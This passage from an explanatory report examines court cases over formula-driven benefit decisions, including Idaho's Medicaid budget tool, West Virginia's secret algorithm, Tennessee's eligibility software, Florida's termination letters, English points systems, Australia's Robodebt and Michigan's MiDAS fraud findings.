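The state appealed against the wider injunction, arguing that a lower budget took nothing from anyone until an official refused a particular service. The Ninth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, rejected this argument in June 2015. It reasoned that services could not exceed the budget, so a lower budget was in effect a cut in services, and Medicaid's notice rules applied as soon as the state calculated the budget. The judges also held that Idaho law gave participants a property interest in their benefits. The 2011 letters, which gave no reason for the cuts, therefore violated both the Medicaid rules and due process, according to Midpage. The court declined to review the state's later draft.

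### Most of the data was unusable

A clearly written letter can still give the wrong number, and in March 2016 Winmill considered the formula itself. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes what happened to the records the state had collected from 2009 and 2010.

| Stage | Participant records |
|---|---|
| Collected | 3,512 |
| Left after analysts removed plainly wrong records | about 2,200 |
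| Loaded into the statistical software | 998 |
| Used to calculate the weights | 733 |

In 643 records, the Medicaid number matched nothing in the state's systems. Another 243 had obviously incomplete payment totals, and one record gave a participant's budget as $24 million. The software could not use 265 of the 998 records it received, and the state did not find out why at the time. A later analysis showed that essential assessment answers were missing.

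Winmill wrote that the state had not used 66 percent of the original sample. That figure fits only the records left after analysts removed the first 1,300. The state did not use 79 percent of the full 3,512 records.

The state replied that the 733 remaining records were still a statistically significant sample. That many records can be enough if the missing people resemble those who remain, but the state's own analyst had found that a change in record-keeping left the region around Caldwell substantially underrepresented. Winmill added that so many known errors pointed to unknown ones and to poor quality control. Incomplete payment records that look plausible are the most dangerous because nobody removes them. The ruling did not establish whether the missing people had needed more care than average, so the bad data could have pushed budgets up or down.

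The evidence that the formula gave some people too little was stronger. One state official estimated that it produced inadequate budgets for up to 10 percent of participants, and another estimated that about 15 percent might need more. The state countered that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. Winmill answered that this could be true even while hundreds of people got too little, as could happen with any formula that predicts averages.

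Human reviewers often disagreed with the formula too. The state once had a step called reconsideration, in which a person reviewed the software's figure, and 62 percent of the budgets reviewed were raised. By abolishing this step, the state removed a check that regularly changed results. The 62 percent is not an error rate for the whole programme, though, because people who were content with their budgets had little reason to seek a review.

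Officials knew they needed to recalculate the formula every year but had not done so. They had also never counted how many people received too little. The programme manager testified that the department had always meant to test the tool, and that lawyers had advised it to stop any testing during the lawsuit.

Winmill concluded that the unreliable tool arbitrarily deprived participants of their property and so violated due process. He left the two sides to work out how to fix it, though their experts disagreed, and said he was not requiring perfection. He also rejected the plaintiffs' broadest arguments. Idaho could still limit budgets, and he would not presume that every cut put a person at serious risk of entering an institution.

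### An appeal few people could use

Since the formula would always fail some people, Winmill considered whether an appeal could correct its errors. Each appeal began with an informal review by one of two programme managers, who could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it. The legislature had imposed this test in 2011, but neither it nor the department had defined the test. People who lost the review were not told why.

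Many participants could not appeal without help. A service coordinator, whose job was to help participants plan their care, said in a written statement that most of her clients could not read the notice. She described hours of preparation for hearings that usually took two to four hours. In 2015, 859 participants had no guardian and did not live with a close relative. In 2009, the state had dropped its rule on paying coordinators for advocacy. When a lawyer asked how the department made sure that people with no one to help them could appeal, the programme manager answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

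Even a well-prepared appellant could not use the most important document, the booklet in which an assessor had scored their abilities and behaviour. Assessors copied the scores by hand from this booklet of about 20 pages, the Scales of Independent Behavior, onto worksheets and added them up. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at their own booklet but not copy it, and the state would not allow the booklet at hearings. Its publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, said copying would cost it money and let people prepare their answers in advance.

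Winmill weighed the publisher's concern against the importance of the scores and the risk of mistakes, and found that the ban violated due process. Participants needed only the scoring pages and worksheets, and a protective order could limit who else saw them. He gave the state 90 days to file plans for four changes:

- letting participants see the relevant parts of the booklet and use them at a hearing
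- securing a commitment from a competent person to help each participant before the state confirmed a cut
- defining "health and safety" and the evidence needed to prove it
- improving the budget tool and testing it regularly

### A second secret manual

The two sides settled, and Winmill approved the agreement in January 2017. Participants who signed a copyright form could now get copies of their completed booklets, and the state agreed to replace the budget tool. A working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers compared three assessments, and the state chose the Supports Intensity Scale, which belongs to the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities.

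The new method would have used an interview instead of a regression. In the interview, which covers 49 items, the assessor and the participant try to agree on what kind of help the participant needs, how often, and for how much time in a day, and they rate each of these from 0 to 4. The ratings place the participant in a support level. The state would then have looked up a typical package of services for that level and the participant's living arrangements, and multiplied the hours in the package by the price of each service. Most people would find this easier to check than a list of regression weights.

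But in late 2021 the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for the user's manual, which tells assessors how to choose the ratings, and the association refused to let participants see it. The state asked the court to rule that it could withhold the manual, arguing that its new notice would already show every item, the person's rating and the scoring key.

Magistrate Judge Candy Dale turned the state down in August 2023. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023) explains that the scoring key was not enough because only the manual sets out what the assessor should consider for an item such as "interacting with community members". Dale wrote that the assessment remained a "black box" without the manual. A participant who believed a rating of 2 should be 3 could not show that the assessor had departed from the instructions, or question the assessor properly at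 a hearing.

Dale ruled only that participants might need all or part of the manual when they received an appealable notice, usually of a cut. The plaintiffs had asked for access only on request, after the assessment, and with a signed copyright form. Seeing the manual only after the assessment would largely prevent coached answers, although someone who had read it could still use it the following year. Dale also suggested that independent assessors with access to the manual could help people appeal and testify for them. The state proposed a fresh assessment by a different assessor, but she doubted that this would do more than postpone the problem. Anyone could apparently buy the manual on the association's website, which stated a policy on buyers' qualifications but did not require proof.

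In April 2023, before the ruling, the association gave notice that it would not renew its contract with Idaho's assessment company. It later offered to renew if only trained assessors used the manual. In July it told the state that participants could not have the manual under any circumstances. The court upheld Dale's decision in March 2024, and Idaho lost the tool it had designed its new system around. At the time of Dale's ruling, the ACLU of Idaho said that 20 other states and the District of Columbia were using the same scale.

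### Why a fair replacement has taken a decade

The settlement set a goal of finishing the new tool by about 2019. When the state missed it, Winmill set a deadline of June 2022, and the state missed that too. In March 2025 he held the department in contempt of court. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) examines the state's three explanations for the delay.

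The first was the extra federal pandemic funding for home care that Idaho accepted in 2021, on condition that it did not use the money to replace its own spending. The state said federal officials told it to run the old and new assessments side by side while the condition lasted. It decided that two assessments would burden participants too much and put off the new tool until after March 2024. Winmill thought the concern had merit, but the department had not looked for money to run both systems or asked him for more time. This was the main reason he found it in contempt.

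Winmill was more sympathetic to the department about the manual. The plaintiffs' lawyers had sat on the working group, and apparently nobody had thought to ask whether participants could see the manual. The department also blamed the plaintiffs for refusing to approve its plans for testing the tool and helping people appeal, but Winmill replied that it could have brought those plans to him without their approval.

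The department lost some of those years because it did not ask the court for help or an extension. A larger problem was that almost everything in the new system depended on one assessment that the state did not own. The support levels, service packages and notices were all based on the Supports Intensity Scale, so the state lost years of work when the publisher withdrew. Idaho could have discovered this problem quickly by asking about the manual before it chose the scale, and it had good reason to ask because Winmill had already ruled against secrecy over the previous assessment.

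Winmill called the contempt finding a close call and ordered the department to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for one year of monitoring. He refused to make the old formula optional in the meantime because he thought this would further delay its replacement. After more than 13 years on the case, he wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best" when supervising settlements of this kind.

The delay has done less harm than it might have, because the settlement protects existing budgets. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* tells participants that their budget will stay at the highest level they have received since July 2011, and that the state will pay a trained helper if they appeal. People who joined later have less protection because they have no budget from before the 2011 change, so they start with a figure from the tool that the court condemned.

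In late 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps the two sides reach decisions and reports to the judge. Ruby Moore, who runs a disability rights organisation in Georgia, took the role after the plaintiffs' lawyers consulted people who use the programme. In September 2025 the state's consultants held public sessions on choosing another assessment, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025).

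Four months later the department was still looking for a new model and described itself as back to "square one" in the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026). According to the paper, the court ordered the department to find a completely different model. Dale's ruling, however, had allowed the state to use the scale if participants could see the manual or get an adequate substitute, but the publisher would not supply the scale on those terms. The paper also suggests legislators could take back money they approved in 2022 for services linked to the settlement. Together with an earlier 4 percent cut, this would leave payment rates for residential support providers 10 percent lower than in September 2025.

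## What have courts required of agencies that use a formula?

Judge Winmill let Idaho keep using a formula but ordered the state to improve it. Other courts have also mostly let agencies use formulas, but require them to explain each result and give people a real chance to correct it. In the United States, this duty comes mainly from two Supreme Court decisions of the 1970s.

### The Supreme Court on cutting benefits

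In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New Yorkers on welfare objected that officials could stop their payments before holding a full hearing. The Supreme Court ruled that the hearing must come first. The state also had to give its reasons in advance, let recipients appear in person and question witnesses against them, and have an impartial official decide. The Court was concerned that people with no other income would have nothing to live on while they waited for an appeal.

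*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) was about disability benefits. George Eldridge wanted a hearing before the Social Security Administration stopped his payments, and he lost. Disability insurance does not depend on financial need, the agency relied mostly on medical reports, and Eldridge could have a full hearing afterwards and collect back pay if he won. The Court set out three factors that judges still weigh when they decide how much procedure the government owes someone:

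- what the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a wrong result, and how much an extra safeguard would help
- the government's interest, including what the safeguard would cost

On the first factor, home care is closer to welfare than to Eldridge's disability payments, because Medicaid serves people with low incomes and back pay cannot make up for months without help eating or washing.

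Software mainly affects the other two factors. Judges don't put numbers on them, but an invented example shows how software changes the balance. Suppose a state cuts the home care of 1,000 people, and assessors have made unrelated mistakes in 50 of the cases. At $500 each, a hearing for everyone costs $500,000, or $10,000 for each mistake corrected. Now suppose the assessors made no mistakes, but a coding error caused 200 wrong cuts. The hearings cost the same and may correct nothing, because every answer on the form is right and the hearing officer cannot see the code. A $50,000 independent test of the software could expose the error and allow all 200 cases to be corrected, at $250 each. Systematic errors therefore reduce the value of additional hearings and make disclosure and testing much more valuable.

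The Court also wrote in *Mathews* that procedures should suit typical cases, not rare exceptions. This helps claimants when a software fault affects hundreds of people in the same way. It helps less when a generally accurate formula fails someone with unusual needs, because the agency can point to the formula's low overall error rate.

Governments have more freedom when a legislature changes a rule for everyone. Congress reduced a food-stamp deduction for working households from 20 to 18 percent of their earnings, and Massachusetts sent a general notice that did not tell each household its new amount. The Supreme Court upheld the notice in *Atkins v. Parker* (1985). An agency has a weaker argument when it changes a formula itself and the result depends on each person's answers, as in Idaho.

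### What each legal claim can achieve

Lawyers have relied heavily on due process and on the laws that govern how agencies make rules, according to *How Automated Benefits Determinations Violate Disabled People's Constitutional Due Process Rights* (2021), a report by the disability rights organisation DREDF. They have also used the Medicaid statute and disability discrimination law. Courts can order different remedies under each.

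| Claim | What the claimant must show | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate notice | The letter does not explain the decision or how to challenge it | A proper letter, and the old level of help until the agency sends one |
| No ascertainable standard | Nobody can find out which rules produced the result | Disclosure of the rules, or new ones that people can check |
| Unpublished rule | The agency skipped the public notice that the law requires | A ban on using the rule until the agency adopts it properly |
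| Medicaid statute | The agency broke federal rules on notices, hearings or eligibility | Compliance with those rules in future decisions |
| Disability discrimination | The process shuts out disabled people or burdens them more than others | Changes to the process, such as help with forms |

A claim about notice is often the easiest to prove, because the letter is the evidence. It can lead to an order that protects people for years, as it did in Idaho. But an agency can satisfy such an order by sending a clearer letter about the same formula. A win over an unpublished rule can be just as limited. After losing such a case, Arkansas held public hearings and brought its formula back.

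Claims about standards require a closer look at the formula and are harder to win. The federal judge in Arkansas rejected one, while a judge in West Virginia accepted one the same year. One difference is that an expert could work through Arkansas's formula by hand in court, while West Virginia's remained secret even from the official in charge of the programme.

Claims that rely on the Medicaid statute alone have become riskier. In *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* (2025), the Supreme Court held that patients cannot sue a state to enforce Medicaid's rule on free choice of provider, and it set a demanding test for lawsuits over other parts of the statute. The case was not about hearings, and claims under the Constitution do not depend on it.

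### West Virginia's secret algorithm

West Virginia's waiver for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities had 4,534 places and a waiting list of more than 1,100. From about 2011, a contractor, APS Healthcare, set each person's budget with a secret algorithm that it owned and had based on the services similar people used in 2010. APS's letters gave the amount but did not explain it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia in *Michael T. v. Bowling* (2016).

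At first, people given a low budget could often get more, because APS routinely approved requests for increases. In September 2014 state officials found that the programme was overspending and took over these decisions. The number of people approved to exceed their budget fell from 1,962 in 2014 to 466 in 2015.

The state argued that it still made exceptions to keep people safe and out of institutions. Judge Thomas Johnston found that its records contradicted this. Some refusal letters gave no reason except that the request exceeded the budget. Hearing officers believed that policy barred them from exceeding the budget unless a person's needs had changed since the assessment. The agency won every fair hearing in the 2015–16 fiscal year.

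Johnston applied the *Mathews* factors in September 2016. The plaintiffs could lose care and end up in an institution. The risk of error was high because no one could tell how the algorithm worked, and the state official who ran the programme testified that she did not know the variables or their weights. He saw little evidence that clear standards would cost the state more. He ordered the state to restore the named plaintiffs' 2014 budgets, but said he was not ruling on whether the amounts were too low.

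West Virginia had already lost a similar case in 2004, when a court restored care to people on its waiver for older and disabled adults after a challenge over poor notices and a lack of ascertainable standards (National Health Law Program's *Cyrus ex rel. McSweeney v. Nusbaum, Southern District of West Virginia*). Seven years later, officials still adopted a secret algorithm for another waiver.

This time the state replaced the algorithm with a set of tables that it planned to publish. A person's living situation determines a base range, and four kinds of need can add fixed amounts. The state gave the court an example of someone who lives with family, has extremely serious behaviour problems and is at level 4 for motor skills:

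| | Lower figure | Upper figure |
|---|---|---|
| Base for living with family | $38,283 | $44,231 |
| Extremely serious behaviour problems | +$4,287 | +$4,287 |
| Motor skills, level 4 | +$5,836 | +$5,836 |
| Budget | $48,406 | $54,354 |

The state's own figure was $47,087 to $53,035. Johnston noticed that the state had used the amount for less serious behaviour, which made the budget $1,319 too low. Nobody could have caught that mistake in the old algorithm, but the new tables still did not explain everything. Johnston could not tell how the state converted test scores into the four levels of motor skills, so he assumed that it divided the range of scores. The plaintiffs said they did not know where "moderately serious" behaviour ended and "extremely serious" behaviour began.

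Letters would now explain the budget and any change from the previous year. A panel of at least three people, one with medical training, would have 15 days to decide whether someone needed services above the budget to avoid a heightened risk of institutionalisation. If the panel refused, a hearing officer could grant them. The state also kept each budget within 20 percent of what the person had spent in 2016. It calculated that without this limit, 35.2 percent of members would have gained more than 20 percent and 6.8 percent would have lost more than 20 percent. But 2016 was a low baseline for anyone whose services the state had cut in 2015.

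In March 2018, in *Michael T. v. Crouch*, Judge Johnston of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia let the injunction expire for each plaintiff once that plaintiff had been assessed under the new system. The plaintiffs objected that many budgets would fall, but he replied that due process concerns the procedure and not the amount. The state's consultants had used regression on 2016 spending to choose the variables for the new tables. West Virginia had therefore replaced a secret statistical formula with a public one that allowed exceptions, which was an improvement but did not guarantee anyone enough care.

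Most people in the programme never got their old budgets back through the court. Johnston allowed the lawsuit to cover everyone subject to the algorithm, but he did not extend the injunction to them. The state had argued that extending it would cost tens of millions of dollars and stop it from adding 50 places, according to a later order in *T. et al v. Bowling et al* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia). More than 1,100 people were on the waiting list, so the argument had some force. In September 2018 Johnston dismissed the claims as moot because the old system no longer existed. Anyone who wanted to challenge the new one would have to file another lawsuit (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Michael T. v. Bowling*).

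### Eligibility software in Tennessee and termination letters in Florida

Tennessee's software affected whether people kept their Medicaid coverage at all. The state's programme, TennCare, covers about 1.7 million people. In March 2019 it introduced a computer system called TEDS to determine who was eligible. Thirty-five children and adults brought a class action in 2020. In August 2024, after a five-day trial, Judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled that TennCare had violated the Constitution, the Medicaid Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act.

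A person can qualify for TennCare in dozens of ways, some of them easy to miss, and the state must consider all of them before it ends someone's coverage. Dana, an invented claimant, has been disabled since childhood. She receives Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a cash benefit for people with low incomes, which automatically qualifies her for Medicaid. When her father retires, she starts to receive Social Security on his record, and the extra money ends her SSI. The law requires the state to ignore that Social Security income, so she may still qualify for Medicaid. If the software doesn't check this category, it will treat her income as too high.

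Crenshaw found that programming errors and design defects meant that TEDS did not consistently consider every eligibility category, even when TennCare already had the necessary information. He also found disability discrimination, because some of the neglected categories were for disabled people. TennCare nevertheless told people in its notices that it had considered every basis for eligibility, and it cited a 95-page set of regulations to support the decision. The notices did not mention that people could ask for leniency if they had a good reason for missing a requirement, or have their case reconsidered if they sent missing documents within 90 days.

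TennCare also refused hearings to people whose appeals did not raise what it called a "valid factual dispute". Dana would have struggled to meet that test. She would have had to know about an obscure category to identify the mistake, and the state would have assured her in its notice that it had already considered that category. In *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), Judge Crenshaw of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee held that the policy denied people hearings to which they had a right.

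The state won on five of the 15 questions that Crenshaw had agreed to decide for the whole class. For example, the plaintiffs failed to prove that TennCare had no system for granting accommodations to disabled people, or that its in-person help was poor enough to break the law.

The ruling did not settle what TennCare must do. The plaintiffs wanted the state to reinstate every class member who still lacked coverage and keep them covered until it had properly reassessed them. TennCare (2024) objected that this would cover hundreds of thousands of people who had given no evidence at the trial. That is a fair objection to permanent reinstatement, since many of them may have been ineligible, but it is weaker against temporary reinstatement, because only a proper reassessment can show which of them TennCare wrongly removed.

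Crenshaw sent the two sides to mediation and planned a hearing on the remedy if mediation failed, according to the Tennessee Justice Center's *A.M.C. v. Smith, Middle District of Tennessee*. In September 2024 he confirmed that his ruling was not final and that the time to appeal had not begun (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* (2024)). No final judgment or appeal appears to have followed.

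Florida's case, which was about termination letters, has gone further. After the pandemic, the state reviewed the eligibility of more than four million people on Medicaid. WUSF (2026) reported that 497,918 people removed on income grounds between March 2023 and March 2024 were still without coverage at the end of that period. State lawyers argued that the letters did not need to give individual facts or explain the law, because the public is presumed to know the law and anyone could ask a call centre or local office for more information (Florida Health Justice Project's *FHJP Court Victory* (2026)). The judge, Marcia Morales Howard, described problems with the call centre and a decades-old state computer system.

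In January 2026 Howard ruled that the letters violated due process. She ordered Florida to include more specific information about income calculations and eligibility standards (Bloomberg Government's *Florida Medicaid Termination Notices Ruled Inadequate* (2026)), and to send proper notices to roughly 500,000 people within two months (WLRN's *Court rules Florida Medicaid termination letters fly in face of federal law* (2026)). A federal appeals court upheld the decision later that year and left the permanent injunction in place, according to the National Health Law Program's *Chianne D. et al v. Jason Weida, Middle District of Florida*. The appeals ruling makes it hard for states in that region to defend letters that give only a result, but it does not require them to make their software more accurate.

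### Points systems in England

English courts have accepted points systems more readily, partly because English law gave disabled people a stronger claim to the care itself. Under the Chronically Sick and Disabled Persons Act 1970, a council had to arrange services to meet a person's needs once it accepted that this was necessary. It could use a points score to help estimate the cost, but it still had to meet those needs.

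The High Court ruled that a panel at Kensington and Chelsea council, in London, had to give Mrs Savva reasons for its funding decision (New Law Journal's *Social security* (2010)). She had filled in a questionnaire, and the council converted her answers into points and then into money. The form warned that the result did "not guarantee any particular allocation of funding", according to The National Archives' *R (Savva) v Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea*. After a hospital visit she completed another questionnaire and scored higher, but the money stayed the same and nobody told her why.

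Savva also challenged the points system itself, which compared her needs with those of other people in the area. The Court of Appeal held in 2010 that the council could use the system to produce an indicative budget, as long as the council then adjusted the figure to meet her needs and explained the final amount (Legal Action Group's *R (Savva) v Kensington & Chelsea RLBC*).

*KM v Cambridgeshire* tested this approach for a severely disabled young man with very high needs. KM challenged the council's January 2010 decision to pay him £84,678 a year for his care. According to the High Court, he argued that the council had not assessed his needs or given reasons, and he also objected to its method. In 2012 the Supreme Court dismissed his appeal. It accepted the points system as a starting point but said a council must then cost the services a person needs in reasonable detail, to see whether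 the figure is too high or too low. The justices thought Cambridgeshire should have explained its costing more fully, but saw no point in cancelling the decision.

The costing requirement gives claimants a check on the amount, which Johnston's ruling did not. In England the council had to compare the figure with the price of the care, whereas a person in West Virginia who wanted more than the budget had to show a heightened risk of institutionalisation. The Care Act 2014 has since replaced the 1970 duty for adults in England, and it defines a personal budget by what it costs the council to meet the person's needs. English claimants still face a serious obstacle, because councils have considerable discretion in deciding what those needs are, and a judge reviewing the decision will not normally reassess them.

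### The limits of going to court

Lawsuits take a long time. The first major ruling against the agency's formula or letters came 14 months after filing in West Virginia and 29 months after filing in Florida. The main rulings against Tennessee's software and Idaho's formula took about four years, although the Idaho court protected people's budgets much earlier. Some Floridians who were due a proper letter in 2026 had lost their coverage almost three years before. By then a person may have gone without treatment, moved into an institution or died.

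Plaintiffs who win are seldom compensated for that time. Instead of damages, the Tennessee plaintiffs asked for a notice telling people about a state procedure through which they might claim past benefits. That procedure is more useful for unpaid medical bills than for home care that nobody provided.

These cases also depend on a small number of lawyers. The National Health Law Program worked on both the Tennessee and Florida cases. In Tennessee it had help from two other nonprofits and a private law firm, Selendy Gay (2024). Crenshaw began his opinion by saying that poor and disabled people should not need "luck, perseverance, or zealous lawyering" to get the health care the law promises them. The plaintiffs in his court had needed all three. People in a state without such lawyers may have no practical way to expose a faulty formula.

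The Supreme Court has since made such work harder to pay for. Civil rights plaintiffs who win can usually make the government pay their lawyers. But in *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), the Court held that plaintiffs do not count as winners if they obtain only a preliminary injunction and the case then becomes moot. The West Virginia case ended that way, and the two sides settled the fees privately in 2019. Today, an agency in the same position could lose the first ruling, replace its formula and not have to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers.

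## Why did unlawful automated debts last so long?

Challenging whole systems in Tennessee and Florida took lawyers and years of litigation. Australians who dispute a welfare decision can go to a tribunal, which is cheaper and can decide the case afresh. From 2016, hundreds of them did so to challenge debts raised by a scheme called Robodebt, and won. The government accepted the tribunal's result in each case but kept using the same method on everyone else until November 2019.

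### How averaging created debts

Robodebt compared tax records with benefit records. The tax records showed what an employer had paid someone over a period, which could be a whole financial year, while the benefit records showed what the person had declared each fortnight. If the two did not match and the person did not explain why, the software divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights and treated the result as the person's income for each one.

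Mia, an invented claimant, earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, or A$26,000 in total. She then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the financial year. She correctly reports no income and receives A$550 a fortnight. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above A$100. Mia's employer tells the tax office only that it paid her A$26,000 that year, so the software calculates:

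assumed income = A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

| For each fortnight on benefits | What happened | What the software assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$550 | A$100 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

Mia owes nothing, because Australian law bases the benefit on what a person actually earns each fortnight. The department could also add a 10 percent penalty, which in her case would be A$585.

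If Mia's employer had given exact dates, the software would have put all her wages in the first half of the year and found no debt. But they would not have protected a casual worker whose shifts varied. Averaging could also miss real overpayments. Under the same rules, someone on benefits all year who hid A$2,600 earned in a single fortnight would average A$100 a fortnight and appear to owe nothing.

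According to Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the federal government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, or roughly A$4,100 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, sometimes by taking their tax refunds or deducting money from later benefits. Some of these people had been overpaid, and the department later recalculated their debts from other evidence. But the government has admitted that income averaging alone gave it no proper legal basis to demand money from anyone.

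### Why officials went ahead

Government lawyers warned of the problem before Robodebt began. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the overview in which Catherine Holmes, who led a royal commission into the scheme, described their warnings. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. In February 2015, officials told two ministers that the department thought the plan would need new legislation. The proposal sent to cabinet soon afterwards did not mention averaging and said that no legislation was necessary.

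Holmes found that Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had apparently changed. Morrison rejected the finding. The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, so officials had a strong reason not to reopen the question.

Those savings depended on removing staff from the process. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, had compared its records with tax data for years, but had treated a mismatch only as a reason to check a file. Each year, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the files most likely to contain an overpayment. They contacted the recipient and, if that did not explain the mismatch, required the employer to supply details. An officer who asked Mia when she had worked would have closed her case.

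Robodebt started with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. Checking them all at the old rate would have taken more than 40 years. The department made the tax figure its main evidence and required recipients to disprove it. Some recipients had to find payslips from about five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months, and some employers had closed or would not help.

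Many people never had a chance to respond. The department wrote to old addresses and to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 percent of people made contact, so officials could have expected the software to average most of the others' incomes. Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. Some recipients logged on and correctly confirmed their total income for the year, but were not warned that the software would then average it and produce a debt.

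These problems were public by early 2017, and Holmes concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then. She found that Alan Tudge, the human services minister, had instead abused his power by using information about recipients in the media to distract from criticism. Tudge rejected this finding too.

### Tribunal rulings that changed one case at a time

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging could not lawfully establish a debt, and he reached the same conclusion in four more cases that year. Holmes counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt based on averaging was accurate, and 114 in which it accepted averaging, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The 114 decisions are a weaker defence of averaging than they appear, because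 Holmes found that they had not considered the law relevant to whether it was lawful.

A tribunal member can replace a decision but cannot order the department to change its method for other people. Even if all 431 cases had cancelled a debt, they would have helped only about 0.1 percent of the people affected. If the government disagreed with the tribunal, it could have appealed and obtained a ruling that settled the question, but it never appealed Carney's decisions or the similar ones that followed.

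An appeal would also have made the dispute public. The tribunal heard these cases in its first tier, where hearings were private and decisions unpublished, but second-tier decisions were public. The department lost only one debt, worth about A$4,100 on average, when it lost a first-tier case, but losing an appeal could have put the whole A$1.763 billion at risk. It therefore had a strong financial reason not to appeal, whatever individual officials were thinking.

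Some senior officials did not know what the tribunal had decided. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, told the royal commission that she had never read a key 2017 ruling against the scheme (The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023)). Neither department had a system for studying tribunal decisions or sharing them with the other.

Carney's term on the tribunal ended in September 2017. Holmes found too little evidence to conclude that the government had let it lapse to avoid scrutiny. Carney was then free to criticise the scheme publicly, and in 2018 he published an article on why it was illegal. The article and another tribunal decision led the Department of Social Services to ask an outside law firm for advice. In August 2018 the firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible. Officials neither had the draft finalised nor acted on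 it, and the scheme continued for another 15 months.

The government kept raising the unlawful debts until their legality was challenged in court. In November 2019 it stopped raising debts from income averaging alone and conceded a Federal Court case brought by one recipient, Deanna Amato. A class action began the same month. The judge who approved its first settlement in 2021 said the government could have avoided the hardship by following the tribunal's decisions or appealing to a court.

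The failure to act on tribunal decisions has continued since Robodebt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined four agencies and found that none had a public, agency-wide plan for learning from tribunal decisions. In many cases, the agency sent documents but did not attend the hearing. In October 2024 the Department of Social Services again declined to follow a tribunal decision, this time over a different method of dividing people's pay between fortnights. It said it would review the affected debts using its own reading of the law.

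### The second settlement

The 2021 settlement paid about A$112 million, on top of refunds of the debts. The royal commission then made public thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. These supported a more serious claim, that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Two class members tried to appeal the first settlement, and in 2025 the government agreed to a new one.

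Beach approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million for compensation. People who repaid money they did not owe can take A$1,750 without proving loss. Those who repaid nothing, or whose recalculated debt was at least as large as what they had paid, can get A$1,000 if they show the demand harmed them. Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may lead to a much larger payment. Close relatives of someone who died can also claim for psychiatric illness if the demand contributed to the death.

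In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia expects the fixed payments to finish by March 2027 and individual payments to start in mid-2028, about 13 years after the scheme began. About 125,000 people registered, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, so at least 300,000 of those affected will get nothing from the new fund. One objector had warned that vulnerable people would not realise they had to register, because the first settlement had not required it. Any leftover compensation money goes back to the government.

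### What the royal commission recommended

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a single legal framework for automation in public services. It said agencies that automate decisions should explain the process in plain language on their websites, give people a clear way to seek review, and make their business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine. It also asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to audit automated systems for technical faults and for fairness to the people who use them.

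Publishing the rules would have helped, because an outside expert could have found the flaw in averaging by reading a one-page description. An audit body would also have helped, since it could have examined the method without waiting for a claimant to appeal.

The commission also proposed that the tribunal's replacement publish important first-tier welfare decisions, and that agencies report significant rulings to senior officials. The Australian Government said it accepted, fully or in principle, all the recommendations it counted. But accepting a recommendation to "consider" a law does not commit a government to passing one. According to an opinion article in The New Daily (2026), nothing had changed on the legal framework or the audit body, although software was by then setting funding for older people's care.

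### Fraud findings in Michigan and full repayment in the Netherlands

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake in the same years, and also accused people of fraud. Its MiDAS software, introduced in October 2013, compared claimants' reports with employers' and sometimes spread a quarter's wages evenly over the weeks. A person who worked for part of a quarter and claimed benefits for the rest could therefore appear to have hidden earnings. MiDAS sent flagged claimants a short multiple-choice questionnaire about their intentions and gave them ten days to answer. If they did not reply, it could issue a fraud finding without any official looking at the case. The state then demanded the money back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

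The agency later reviewed 22,427 of these fully automated findings and reversed 93 percent, hence the figure of more than 20,000 false accusations. A wider review in 2017 found that 85 percent of 40,195 automated findings were wrong, as were 44 percent of 22,589 findings in which staff had taken some part. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure exactly how much they helped, but their involvement was not enough to make an accusation reliable.

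In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could sue the state for damages for violating their due process rights under Michigan's constitution. The state settled for $20 million. The lawsuit took seven years, but the plaintiffs won compensation, which people who lose Medicaid care seldom get.

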